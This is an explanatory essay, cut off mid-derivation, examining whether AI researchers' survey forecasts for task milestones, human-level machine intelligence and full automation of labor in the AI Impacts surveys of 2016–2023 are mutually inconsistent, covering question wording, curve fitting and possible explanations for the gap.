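# Do AI researchers hold inconsistent beliefs about task milestones and human-level AI?

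## What the surveys asked and what researchers answered

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a survey of people who publish AI research. AI Impacts, a research organization, ran it with researchers at Oxford and Yale in 2016, and again in 2022 and 2023. In its best-known questions, respondents estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, when it will outdo people at every task, and when it will outdo them at every occupation.

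In 2023, researchers gave nearly all of the listed tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They gave even odds to machines beating humans at all tasks by 2047, but at all occupations only by 2116. If a job is just a collection of tasks, it is hard to see what would remain to automate in the 69 years between. Many researchers may hold inconsistent beliefs, or the survey may only make it look as if they do. Finding out which requires examining how AI Impacts worded the questions, who answered which ones, and how the answers were combined into a single date.

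### Who took part

The first survey ran from May 3 to June 28, 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that they contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and that 352 (21%) responded. The second survey ran from June 12 to August 3, 2022. It went to a random half of the people who had published at the same conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) responded.

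For the third survey, in October 2023, AI Impacts widened the pool to six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and offered each participant $50. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that invitations went to 18,459 working addresses and 2,778 people responded, or 15%. The wider pool seems not to have changed the results much, since the NeurIPS and ICML authors held similar opinions to the other respondents.

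Response rates like these could produce a skewed sample. Grace and colleagues compared people who answered in 2023 with people who did not, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. This matters for estimating what the whole field thinks, but much less for judging whether the answers agree with one another. People received their questions at random after opening the survey, so those who ignored the invitation are missing from every question alike.

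### What the questions meant

Respondents were given one of two descriptions of human-level AI and asked when it would arrive. One was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues based this on the definition in an earlier survey of experts, which concerned machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". They deliberately made it stricter by requiring machines to do all the work instead of most of it, and to be better and cheaper than humans instead of just as good. They also replaced professions with tasks, which probably seemed less important in 2016 than it does now.

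Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to "carry out the task better and ..." than people. Here, "task" means a whole occupation.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives respondents the same two instructions with both definitions. They should ignore any aspect of the work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a jury member. They should also "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine able to do the work counts even if nobody ever uses it. For HLMI only, respondents should also assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption.

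The surveys used a different test for single tasks, or task milestones. They listed 32 of these in 2016 and 2022, and 39 in 2023. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try, even if no lab would decide to. So the system did not have to exist by the date a respondent named, and it did not have to be cheaper than a person.

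Each milestone also has its own standard of performance. Some standards are modest, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, or playing an unfamiliar computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play. Others are high, such as beating the fastest human runners over five kilometers of city streets in a two-legged robot body. For HLMI, machines must beat human workers on both quality and price in every task.

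### Who answered which question

To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions, and the HLMI and FAOL questions went to different people. In 2023 there were 1,714 valid answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. Because the questions were assigned at random, a large difference between the two sets of answers can't come from one group happening to contain the skeptics. But it also means that nobody in the 2023 survey gave a date for both, so the answers can only be compared between groups.

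Each respondent in 2023 estimated when four of the task milestones would be reached, which gave every task around 250 estimates. Across 39 tasks, that comes to roughly 2,400 people, so most of those who dated HLMI or FAOL must have dated individual tasks too. In 2016, far fewer people judged each task, sometimes as few as 24.

The order of the questions differed too. The FAOL group first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated when that would happen. Only then did they answer the question about all occupations. The HLMI group had no such preliminary questions.

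The HLMI group also had not seen the task milestones before answering, at least in the first two surveys. In 2016 the questions on human-level AI came first and the milestones sixth, though Grace and colleagues say only that this was "roughly" the order. In the 2022 questionnaire, the questions on HLMI or occupations were in the first of seven parts, and those on tasks were in the fifth. The order may have been different in 2023, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions "some changes to the order and flow of the questions".

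### From three numbers to a forecast

Every question about dates came in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents gave the number of years until the probability of the event reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they gave the probability that the event would happen by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. (The HLMI version used 40 years instead of 50, a mistake in an earlier survey that AI Impacts kept so that results could be compared.) In 2022 and 2023, half of the respondents got one format throughout and half got the other.

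Either way, a respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a standard model for waiting times, to these three points. Its cumulative curve starts at zero today and climbs toward 100%, controlled by a shape parameter *k* and a scale parameter *θ*. The analysts choose the values of *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the three points.

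Take an invented respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 70. A gamma curve with *k* = 2 and *θ* = 18 does very well here. Its formula is

F(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/18) · e^(−*t*/18)

which comes to 11%, 50% and 90% at the three dates. It also supplies a probability for every other date, for instance about 30% at 20 years, which this person never stated.

The aggregate forecast is the plain average of these individual curves. With *N* respondents,

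F̄(*t*) = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + F_N(*t*)] / *N*

and the 50% year is the year in which this average reaches one half. If three researchers' curves stand at 85%, 60% and 5% for some year, the aggregate forecast for that year is 50%, even though two of the three think the event more likely than not and the third thinks it very unlikely. An aggregate date therefore need not resemble the date that a typical respondent would give. People who wrote "never" stay in the average as well. In 2023 AI Impacts entered their answer as 100 million years, which for practical purposes adds a zero.

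Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, separates the fitting from the averaging and points out that these steps require judgment. The fitting matters for FAOL because nobody with a fixed-years question gave a probability for any date more than 50 years away, yet the 2023 forecast for FAOL reaches 50% only after 93 years. For these respondents, who were half of the total, the forecast beyond 50 years comes from extending a gamma curve fitted to their answers about nearer dates.

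Before fitting anything, the analysts excluded answers that gave a milestone a lower probability of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible because anything that has happened by the earlier date has also happened by the later one. In 2023 this removed 555 of 17,793 answers (about 3%), from 206 people. Contradictions within a single answer were therefore rare, and some were presumably typing errors or misreadings.

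### The dates

The preprint of the 2023 results, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), presents the forecasts from all three surveys side by side. The last two rows of the table below were calculated by subtraction.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% year | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% year | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% year | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% year | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
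| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| Years from HLMI to FAOL, at 10% | 11 | 21 | 10 |
| Years from HLMI to FAOL, at 50% | 77 | 104 | 69 |

The 2016 counts include answers that later cleaning would have removed. Some published dates also differ slightly. Grace and colleagues give 2136 as the 2016 survey's date for FAOL, possibly because the original abstract rounded the forecast from 122 years to 120. AI Impacts first published the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, and changes to its code and data cleaning later moved it by a year.

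In every survey, the date by which researchers gave FAOL a 50% chance was more than sixty years later than the date for HLMI. At a 10% chance the gap was only a decade or two, so the forecasts differ mainly at higher probabilities. The FAOL dates for 2016 and 2022 are unstable because they rest on fairly few answers, but the gap was still there in the 2023 survey, which had several times as many respondents.

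Katja Grace, who leads the survey series, wrote in AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* in October 2025 that a fourth survey had run in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". That notice was still up in June 2026, and the results do not appear to be out, so the table stops at 2023.

The forecasts for single tasks are much nearer. In 2016 the aggregate forecast gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. In 2023 it did so for all but six of 39, and most of the exceptions were in mathematics and research. (The preprint has "all but four" in one sentence but then lists six.) Four of those six were among the seven tasks new to the 2023 list, so the count for the original 32 rose from 20 to 30, although the ten-year window in the 2023 survey also ends seven years later.

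These numbers contain two gaps that are easy to confuse. One is between the forecast dates for most single tasks and the date for all tasks. In 2023 it was at least 14 years, from 2033 or earlier to 2047, and in 2016 it was at least 35. Machines can't do everything until they can do the hardest thing, so someone may expect most tasks soon and the last ones very late. Such forecasts can be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability and rate no event likelier than something it implies. Whether they are also believable depends on whether the list leaves out enough hard tasks to explain the years between.

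The other gap is between the forecasts for all tasks (HLMI) and all occupations (FAOL). Researchers put FAOL most of a century after HLMI. But if occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can already do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

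## Can nearly every listed task come decades before human-level AI?

Researchers' forecasts can seem inconsistent because they gave nearly every task on the list at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, yet put HLMI 24 years away in 2023 and 45 years away in 2016. The list includes laundry, pop songs and computer code, so it looks like a fair sample of what people do. If it is, then once machines can do nearly everything on it, they should soon be able to do the rest.

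The figures in this argument are right. The trouble is the step from nearly every task to every task.

### The hardest task sets the date

Machines can do all tasks only once they can do the hardest one. So for any year *t*,

P(all tasks by *t*) ≤ the smallest P(task *i* by *t*)

where the right-hand side takes whichever single task is least likely by that year. It follows that the 50% year for HLMI can't be earlier than the latest 50% year for any task it includes. But nothing limits how much later it can be. Someone who expects 38 tasks by 2033 and the 39th in 2090 should put HLMI in 2090 or after, and there is nothing incoherent about that.

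The rule also applies to the aggregate forecasts because they are simple averages. If every respondent rates HLMI as no more likely than each task, the average for HLMI will be no higher than the average for any task, apart from chance differences between the people asked each question.

HLMI can also come late when no single task is especially hard. Suppose each task has a 95% chance of being feasible by 2040. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all of them are feasible by then is just under one half with 14 tasks, 36% (0.95²⁰) with 20, and 0.6% with 100. But if the tasks are fully linked, so that whatever delays one delays them all, the chance stays at 95% however many there are.

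The researchers were much less than 95% confident in their ten-year forecasts. A task whose 50% year is ten years away has a 50% chance of taking longer. If twenty such tasks were independent, the chance of all of them being feasible within ten years would be about one in a million.

Human workers do many thousands of tasks, and the surveys never listed more than 39. A researcher could therefore think that AI will very likely be able to do any given unlisted task by 2040, and still be nearly certain that it will be unable to do at least one of them. How late HLMI should be depends on how independent the obstacles are. A collapse in funding would delay almost everything, and so would failing to build some general ability such as learning on the job. The lack of a good robot hand would delay house wiring but not novel writing. The obstacles are presumably neither fully independent nor fully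 linked, but the surveys did not ask respondents how linked they are.

### How the list was chosen

The listed tasks were problems the field was already considering, rather than a random sample of human work. People mostly work on problems they hope to solve fairly soon. For the first survey, Grace and colleagues developed their questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers, and many of the tasks came with notes on work already under way. In the note on Atari games, respondents read that an existing system beat professional testers at 47% of them. The note on sorting numbers cited three neural-network designs that had been tried on similar problems. Grace and colleagues also pointed out that forecasts for the next decade would be useful for later checking how reliable the experts had been.

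The seven tasks added in 2023 show how much the choice of tasks matters. Most are whole pieces of work, such as wiring a new house or running a machine-learning study and writing the paper, to be done from a short description "without more input from humans". Four of the six tasks that fell outside the ten-year window were new, and with more entries like them, a much smaller share of the list would have fallen inside it. Even with these additions, only four of the 39 tasks need a robot body, and none involves nursing a patient or managing staff.

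In another part of the survey, which didn't use the task list, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. They then extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line. On that projection, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI. This is a rough check, because an area such as speech recognition is much broader than a single task, and "human level" is a vaguer standard than those used for the milestones. But it suggests that the long wait for HLMI has a lot to do with which tasks were on the list.

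Even a complete list of tasks would leave some gap between the milestones and HLMI, because HLMI has a cost requirement that the milestones lack. A robot that folds shirts as fast as the median shop assistant but costs ten times as much to run would meet the laundry milestone without meeting the definition of HLMI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called that definition "a very high bar" for this reason, and noted that it covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones. He found plenty in the survey that made no sense, but thought the 2047 date was within the reasonable range.

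### How far ahead the tasks really are

Researchers expected most of the listed tasks well before HLMI. In 2016, they gave 29 of the 32 tasks a 50% chance of being achieved in less than 18 years, and HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years. They expected the other three tasks much later. By 2023, they expected HLMI so much sooner that many tasks were no longer decades ahead of it, and several were only a few years ahead.

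The table below lists the tasks expected to come last in each survey. The 2016 figures are from Grace and colleagues, and the 2023 figures are from the preprint by Grace and colleagues. The last column was calculated by subtraction.

| Task | Survey | Years until a 50% chance | Compared with HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 2016 | 33 | 12 years before |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 33.8 | 11 years before |
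| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2016 | 43.4 | 1.6 years before |
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 2023 | 12 | 12 years before |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2023 | 12 | 12 years before |
| Wire a new house | 2023 | 17 | 7 years before |
| Run a machine-learning study and write the paper | 2023 | 19 | 5 years before |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2023 | 22 | 2 years before |
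| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | 2023 | 27 | 3 years after |

The original complaint is nearly backwards. If anything is odd about the 2016 forecasts, it is how soon HLMI follows the hardest task. Suppose the chance of machines proving publishable theorems had risen to 51% by the 45th year, when the chance of HLMI reached 50%. That leaves one percentage point for all the futures in which machines can publish mathematics but still do some other task, such as surgery, plumbing or child care, worse or more expensively than people. This is coherent, but only for someone who thinks that the tasks are almost fully linked or that mathematics is very nearly the last task machines will master. Only 31 people gave forecasts for the theorem task in 2016, so the small gap may be partly due to chance.

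The two dates don't move together, either. Between 2016 and 2023 both came forward by about 14 years, the theorem task from about 2059 to 2045 and HLMI from 2061 to 2047, but nearly all of the change in HLMI happened between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues compared those two years using the answers to fixed-probabilities questions, with the most extreme answers trimmed off. The expected wait for HLMI shrank by 12.5 years, while the expected wait for publishable theorems did not change (the confidence interval runs from about seven years longer to seven years shorter). Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the average date moved by one year.

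Perhaps researchers became more optimistic in those fourteen months about hard tasks that weren't on the list. More likely, they weren't basing their HLMI forecasts on particular tasks, and ChatGPT's arrival changed their general impression of AI much more than their view of what it would take to prove a theorem.

### Where the order breaks

In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but they gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-unsolved problem in mathematics only by 2050. They were asked to imagine an AI that is given a list of such problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, and solves one without further human input. If this counts as part of "every task", the forecasts break the rule. The looser standard for milestones makes this worse, since it should make their dates earlier.

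Dávid Matolcsi has pointed out a way around this. HLMI requires machines only to outdo human workers, and nobody knows whether humans could solve the remaining problems. If no person could ever prove some conjecture, machines could be better than people at everything people do and still not have proved it.

That may be right about particular problems, but the milestone requires solving only one of those listed. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, one of the original seven Millennium problems, in the early 2000s. Machines that beat mathematicians at every part of their work should eventually solve another.

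The word "eventually" helps Matolcsi's case, though. The Poincaré conjecture took mathematicians about a century to prove, and machines only somewhat better than mathematicians might well need a few years after HLMI to solve a problem that hard. A careful person could therefore forecast HLMI in 2047 and the solution in 2050. With about 250 estimates per task, the three-year difference could also be chance, so it is weak evidence of confusion.

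Surgeons and AI researchers are a harder case, since people can do those jobs. Respondents in the FAOL group estimated when both occupations would be automated, and in 2023 both dates came after HLMI. Grace and colleagues plot the dates without printing the years, but their chart puts surgeons later than the mathematics problem dated to 2050, and AI researchers later still. They also report that the date for surgeons was later than the 2053 forecast from 2016, which would put it at least six years after HLMI.

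In 2016 surgeons were still on the right side of HLMI, eight years ahead of it. AI researchers were not. Grace and colleagues break these forecasts down by where respondents had studied as undergraduates:

| Where respondents studied | HLMI, years from 2016 | AI researcher, years from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 | 109 |
| North America | 74 | 124 |

Respondents who had studied in Europe predicted that AI research would be automated in 80 years. Forecasts for HLMI differ by 44 years between the two regions in the table, but respondents in both expected the job of AI researcher to be automated at least 50 years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Noise in the sample is unlikely to explain that gap. Either respondents did not think of an occupation as a set of tasks, or they imagined different futures when answering the two questions.

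### How the task forecasts turned out

Many of the 2016 forecasts were for the following decade, so people have started checking them. By one early count, in February 2023, AI had managed 10 of the 32 tasks, when the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. The forecasts' Brier score in that count was 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Multiplying every forecast time by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing every time by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

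Scott Alexander jokes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the only people who predicted the AI revolution were the 352 experts in the survey, but their score was only a little better than a coin-flipper's. The scoring method put the researchers at a disadvantage because it rounded their probabilities down to the nearest one they had stated. Deciding which tasks AI had managed also took a good deal of judgment, and the scorer thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

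Even a good Brier score would not show that the forecasts are consistent, because it measures how well each forecast matches events, and consistency depends only on how the forecasts fit together. Someone who in 2023 expected AI to solve the mathematics problem in 2050 and HLMI to arrive in 2060 followed the hardest-task rule, even if both dates turn out to be badly wrong.

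## Why all occupations are forecast so much later than all tasks

### The argument that the dates conflict

The case that researchers contradicted themselves has three steps:

1. Every occupation is either a task or a collection of tasks.
2. HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.
3. So when HLMI arrives, machines can also do every occupation better and more cheaply, which is FAOL.

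If this is right, then for any year *t*,

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

and FAOL can't have the later date. The wording should even push FAOL a little earlier, because it only requires that machines "could be built" to do each job, while HLMI requires machines that can already do the work.

The survey's designers also saw it this way. Katja Grace meant "task" broadly enough that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes HLMI as "logically required to be after full automation of labor". Grace (2022) called the two "conceptually similar" in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and admitted that leaving the FAOL answers out of the headline forecast biased it. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the dates come out in the wrong order.

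The third step follows from the other two. Deciding what to do and when is part of a job, but it is also a task, so it doesn't show that a job is more than its tasks. The first step is weaker because it depends on what respondents took "task" to mean, and nobody told the HLMI group that a job counts as one. The definition of FAOL uses "the task" for a whole occupation, but only the FAOL group read it.

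### Where the late dates begin

The table below gives the median answers from 2016, before any curve fitting. The first three columns of figures come from the fixed-probabilities questions and the last two from the fixed-years questions.

| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 75% | 95% |
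| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| One of the last occupations | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0.01% | 3% |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

The groups' forecasts differed widely even for the near future. The median probability of arrival within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousandfold difference.

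Respondents were also giving late dates before they reached the question about all occupations. The median forecast for automating the job of AI researcher was 50 years, ten years longer than the other group expected for all tasks. The median was 100 years for the job each person named as one of the last to be automated, and 90 years for FAOL, which was the next question.

FAOL should come no earlier than the automation of any single job, so a median of 90 years for FAOL and 100 for the hardest job is slightly out of order. At least a few respondents must have given FAOL the earlier date, unless some answered only one of the two questions. But the samples were small, and in the other question format the 50-year probabilities are in the right order (3.5% for the hardest job and 3% for FAOL). Respondents generally seem to have dated full automation by thinking of the hardest job they could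 and roughly repeating its date.

The two dates also moved together between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues compared the answers from those years and found that the expected wait had fallen by about 32 years for the last occupation (confidence interval 5 to 59) and 38 years for FAOL (13 to 62). The intervals are very wide, but both estimates are well above the 12.5-year fall for HLMI.

So the FAOL group roughly followed the rule that all occupations are automated when the hardest one is. To explain the gap, we therefore have to explain why people expect particular jobs, such as AI researcher, to last so long. An oddity in the phrase "full automation of labor" would not be enough to explain it.

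The jobs that people named in 2023 offer some clues. Grace and colleagues sorted them into the categories of O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and these five were the most common:

| Category | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

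AI researchers most often expected work like their own to be among the last to be automated. They may know better than most people how hard that work is. They had also just given a date for "AI researcher", so the job would have been fresh in their minds.

### A disruption to science

Only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars, collapses and bans. If they thought these likely, they could reasonably give FAOL a later date even while believing that it would arrive together with HLMI.

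How likely would a disruption have to be? Let *q* be the probability of HLMI by some year if science continues undisturbed, *p* the probability of FAOL by that year with no such assumption, and *d* the probability of a major disruption before then. If HLMI brings FAOL, the undisturbed futures alone give FAOL a probability of at least (1 − *d*) · *q*. So

*p* ≥ (1 − *d*) · *q*, and therefore *d* ≥ 1 − *p*/*q*

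In the 2016 fixed-years answers, the median for HLMI within 40 years was 30%. The median for FAOL within 50 years was 3%, so the median within 40 years can't have been higher. This gives *d* ≥ 1 − 0.03/0.30, or at least 90%. In the fixed-probabilities answers, HLMI reached 50% at 40 years and FAOL reached 10% only at 50 years, so *d* is at least 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 80%.

For 2023, *q* was 50% in 2047. The FAOL forecast was 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so *p* in 2047 was between 10% and 50%. If *p* were 20%, for example, *d* would have to be at least 60%.

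These sums combine answers from different people, so they don't describe any one person's beliefs. They are also minimums, because they assume that a disruption rules out FAOL by the year in question. If some disruptions only slowed research down, *d* would have to be higher.

Researchers probably weren't this gloomy. The survey never asked how likely a disruption was, but their other answers don't suggest that they expected one. The task questions also left out the assumption about science, yet in 2023 respondents expected machines to prove publishable theorems two years before HLMI. If they had thought science would probably break down within a few decades, they should have put the theorem milestone much later.

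Jeffrey Heninger, who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys but was not closely involved in them, doubts this explanation for other reasons. Climate change, nuclear war and a pandemic far worse than COVID all seem too unlikely on these timescales to explain the gap. The gap was already there in 2016, before the campaign group PauseAI existed, so it probably doesn't reflect an expectation that campaigners would halt AI development. Heninger also suspects that most respondents didn't read the questions closely enough to notice the missing assumption. That seems right to me, but given the sums above, the argument doesn't depend on it.

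### Adoption instead of feasibility

Another possibility is that the FAOL group estimated when machines will actually take over every job, instead of when they could. A single job still done by people would then delay FAOL. Mowshowitz thought the gap might make sense if respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job. On this reading, the researchers' beliefs are sensible, and their only mistake was answering a different question from the one they were asked.

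Grace and colleagues raised this possibility in their preprint, based on their experience of testing the questions, though they left it out of the published version. It is certainly an easy slip to make. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, describe FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which is exactly what the instructions ruled out. (Language models did most of the drafting, and human researchers checked the facts.)

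But the FAOL group was warned against this mistake more often than the HLMI group. Both groups read "think feasibility, not adoption" at the start. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the FAOL group also read a reminder in the question about the last occupation, just before they gave that job its very late date. AI Impacts (2022) used the same reminder.

The dates for easier jobs don't look like forecasts of adoption either. In 2016 the median respondent gave truck driving an even chance of becoming fully automatable within ten years. If that were a forecast of adoption, it would mean an even chance that there would be no human truck drivers by 2026. Respondents could have switched to thinking about adoption when they came to harder jobs, but it isn't clear why they would.

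The list of last occupations also gives this explanation little support. Computing and science were the two largest categories, and few people would insist on a human programmer if a machine were better and cheaper. People thinking about adoption might instead name jobs that society would want to keep human, such as priest, judge or politician. Some of the answers under management and the arts may be of this kind.

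### What counts as a task

Respondents may have understood "task" more narrowly than Grace intended. If so, the first step of the argument fails, and the two dates can be compatible because they are forecasts of different events.

One version is that people thought of tasks as mental but of occupations as including physical work. The preprint mentions this too, again from question testing. It would mean that researchers expected robots to need most of a century to catch up with people at physical work, even with help from machines that were better than people at every kind of thinking.

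This version doesn't fit the other answers well. Respondents expected truck driving to be automatable early, and in 2023 they expected a robot to be able to wire a house seven years before HLMI. The forecast for AI researchers is a bigger problem, because respondents put automation of that job later than HLMI even though it involves almost no physical work, so machines that could do every mental task could do it. When people named the jobs they expected to be automated last, they mostly didn't choose manual ones, and construction was not in the top five.

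Another possibility is that people thought of a task as narrow and well specified. A job also includes responsibilities that nobody could write down as clear instructions, such as noticing that a project is no longer worthwhile. A machine might be able to follow any clear instruction and still make a poor manager or scientist. Heninger's best guess is that the gap between the two forecasts has to do with what people imagine a task to be.

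In the 2023 survey, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to run a machine-learning study and write the paper by 2042, but put full automation of the AI researcher's job later than 2053. So they expected machines to be able to do what looks like the central part of the job more than a decade before they could do all of it.

Some of that difference comes from the looser standard for milestones. The milestone also comes with a research question, whereas an AI researcher has to find one, judge whether it is worth a year's work, and often supervise other people. Someone who thinks these are the hard parts could coherently forecast the paper for 2042 and automation of the job for decades later.

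The HLMI definition provides some evidence against the narrow reading, because it gives "being accepted as a jury member" as an example of an aspect of a task. Serving on a jury is a broad role that calls for judgment, so an attentive reader would have had a hint that "task" covered such roles, though the hint is easy to miss.

### The effect of the examples

The questions about particular jobs may have led respondents to give later dates for FAOL. AI Impacts reported in 2016 that asking about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts".

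Heninger suggests that both groups may have treated the examples they saw as typical. The example tasks were mostly easier than the example jobs, so people who saw the tasks would have expected machines to be able to do "everything like this" sooner. But this can't explain the earlier gaps in 2016 and 2022, when the HLMI question came before the task milestones.

A one-sided version avoids this problem. Perhaps the HLMI group had no examples in mind and pictured ordinary tasks, while the FAOL group had just been prompted to think of the hardest work they knew. Both groups would then have had much the same beliefs about AI, but the questions would have led them to draw on different parts of those beliefs. That would be a mistake, probably by the HLMI group, because "every task" includes the hardest ones, and someone who forgets about them will give too early a date.

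Heninger proposes a way to check whether the example milestones shape what people take "all tasks" to mean. By chance, some respondents got harder milestones to forecast than others. If the examples have this effect, respondents who got harder ones should have given later dates for HLMI.

The comparison would have to measure the difficulty of each person's tasks by the dates that other respondents gave for them. Using each person's own dates wouldn't work, because an optimist will give early dates for both the tasks and HLMI, whether or not the tasks influenced the HLMI forecast. The test also requires people to have seen the tasks before forecasting HLMI, so it can only work for 2023, and only if AI Impacts changed the order that year. The earlier surveys could serve as a control, because their respondents forecast HLMI before seeing the tasks, so the tasks can't have influenced those forecasts.

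AI Impacts has made the anonymized answers public, so this would not need a new survey. A positive result would show that examples can change the date researchers give for HLMI. As Heninger points out, it would not show which date better reflects what they believe.

### Reluctance to imagine losing control

A commenter on Heninger's analysis suggests that many researchers may have put FAOL far into the future to avoid admitting that it would amount to AI taking over. The commenter's reasoning is that doing all the work includes making all the decisions, from running a company to governing a country, while many researchers think of AI as a tool that people control.

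If the late dates come from reluctance to let machines make decisions, they are wishful thinking and poor evidence of when machines will be able to do the work. But "every task" includes making decisions just as much as "every occupation" does, so the same reluctance should have made the HLMI forecasts later too. The explanation works only if occupations make people think of power and tasks do not. That is possible, since "chief executive" is an occupation, but management ranked only fourth among the jobs people expected to be automated last.

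Researchers also did not generally avoid unpleasant thoughts about AI. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

### The wait after human-level AI

In another part of the survey, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty years of HLMI's arrival. AI Impacts reports medians of 10% for two years and 60% for thirty years, from 282 answers in 2023. The thirty-year median in 2016 was 50%.

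Being vastly better at all professions is a higher standard than FAOL, so FAOL should come sooner. The typical respondent's answer to this question therefore implies at least a 50% chance that FAOL arrives within thirty years of HLMI. But the separate forecasts for the two are 69 years apart. The comparison is rough, because the 50% year for FAOL also depends on how likely HLMI is to come very late, which can make the gap between the two 50% years longer than the typical wait. Still, it suggests that a narrow idea of "task" explains only part of the gap, and that some of it comes from asking about the two events separately.

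A long gap between automating all tasks and automating all occupations would also be strange in itself. Mowshowitz asks what respondents think the years after 2047 will look like if AI does AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations while some jobs remain out of its reach. The narrow reading weakens this objection, since people might still have to choose the research questions. The objection still has some force, though, because the median respondent gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within thirty years of HLMI.

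Mowshowitz concludes that researchers were thinking more clearly about HLMI, and would treat the FAOL date of 2116 as meaningless except for comparison with other years' answers to the same question. Heninger is less sure. If respondents took "task" narrowly, the HLMI date of 2047 is for machines that might be unable to replace an AI researcher, and FAOL could be closer to what most people mean by human-level AI. The FAOL group had also thought about specific jobs before answering, and their FAOL dates roughly matched their dates for the hardest job they could name, which is a reason not to dismiss their answers.

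## Do researchers contradict themselves, or does the survey produce the gap?

Because nobody in the 2023 survey dated both HLMI and FAOL, any claim that researchers contradict themselves has to rest on the group averages.

### From averages to individuals

Suppose every researcher thinks FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. The averages must then come out in the same order, as they do for these three invented respondents:

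| | HLMI by 2047 | FAOL by 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 85% | 90% |
| Respondent B | 60% | 60% |
| Respondent C | 5% | 15% |
| Average | 50% | 55% |

The FAOL average can fall below 50% only if at least one of the three rates FAOL less likely than HLMI. If A gave FAOL 10%, the average would drop to 28%, even if B and C were still coherent. So a reversed average shows that some people break the rule, but not that most do.

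In the real survey, the two averages come from different people, but random assignment makes each a good estimate of what the whole sample would have answered. Since the averages are reversed, some people would give inconsistent answers depending on which questions they got.

The averages also set a minimum for how many. Let *s* be the share of people who would rate FAOL less likely than HLMI by some year. Each of them can push the averages apart by at most 100 percentage points, and everyone else adds nothing to the difference or reduces it. So

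*s* ≥ average HLMI probability − average FAOL probability

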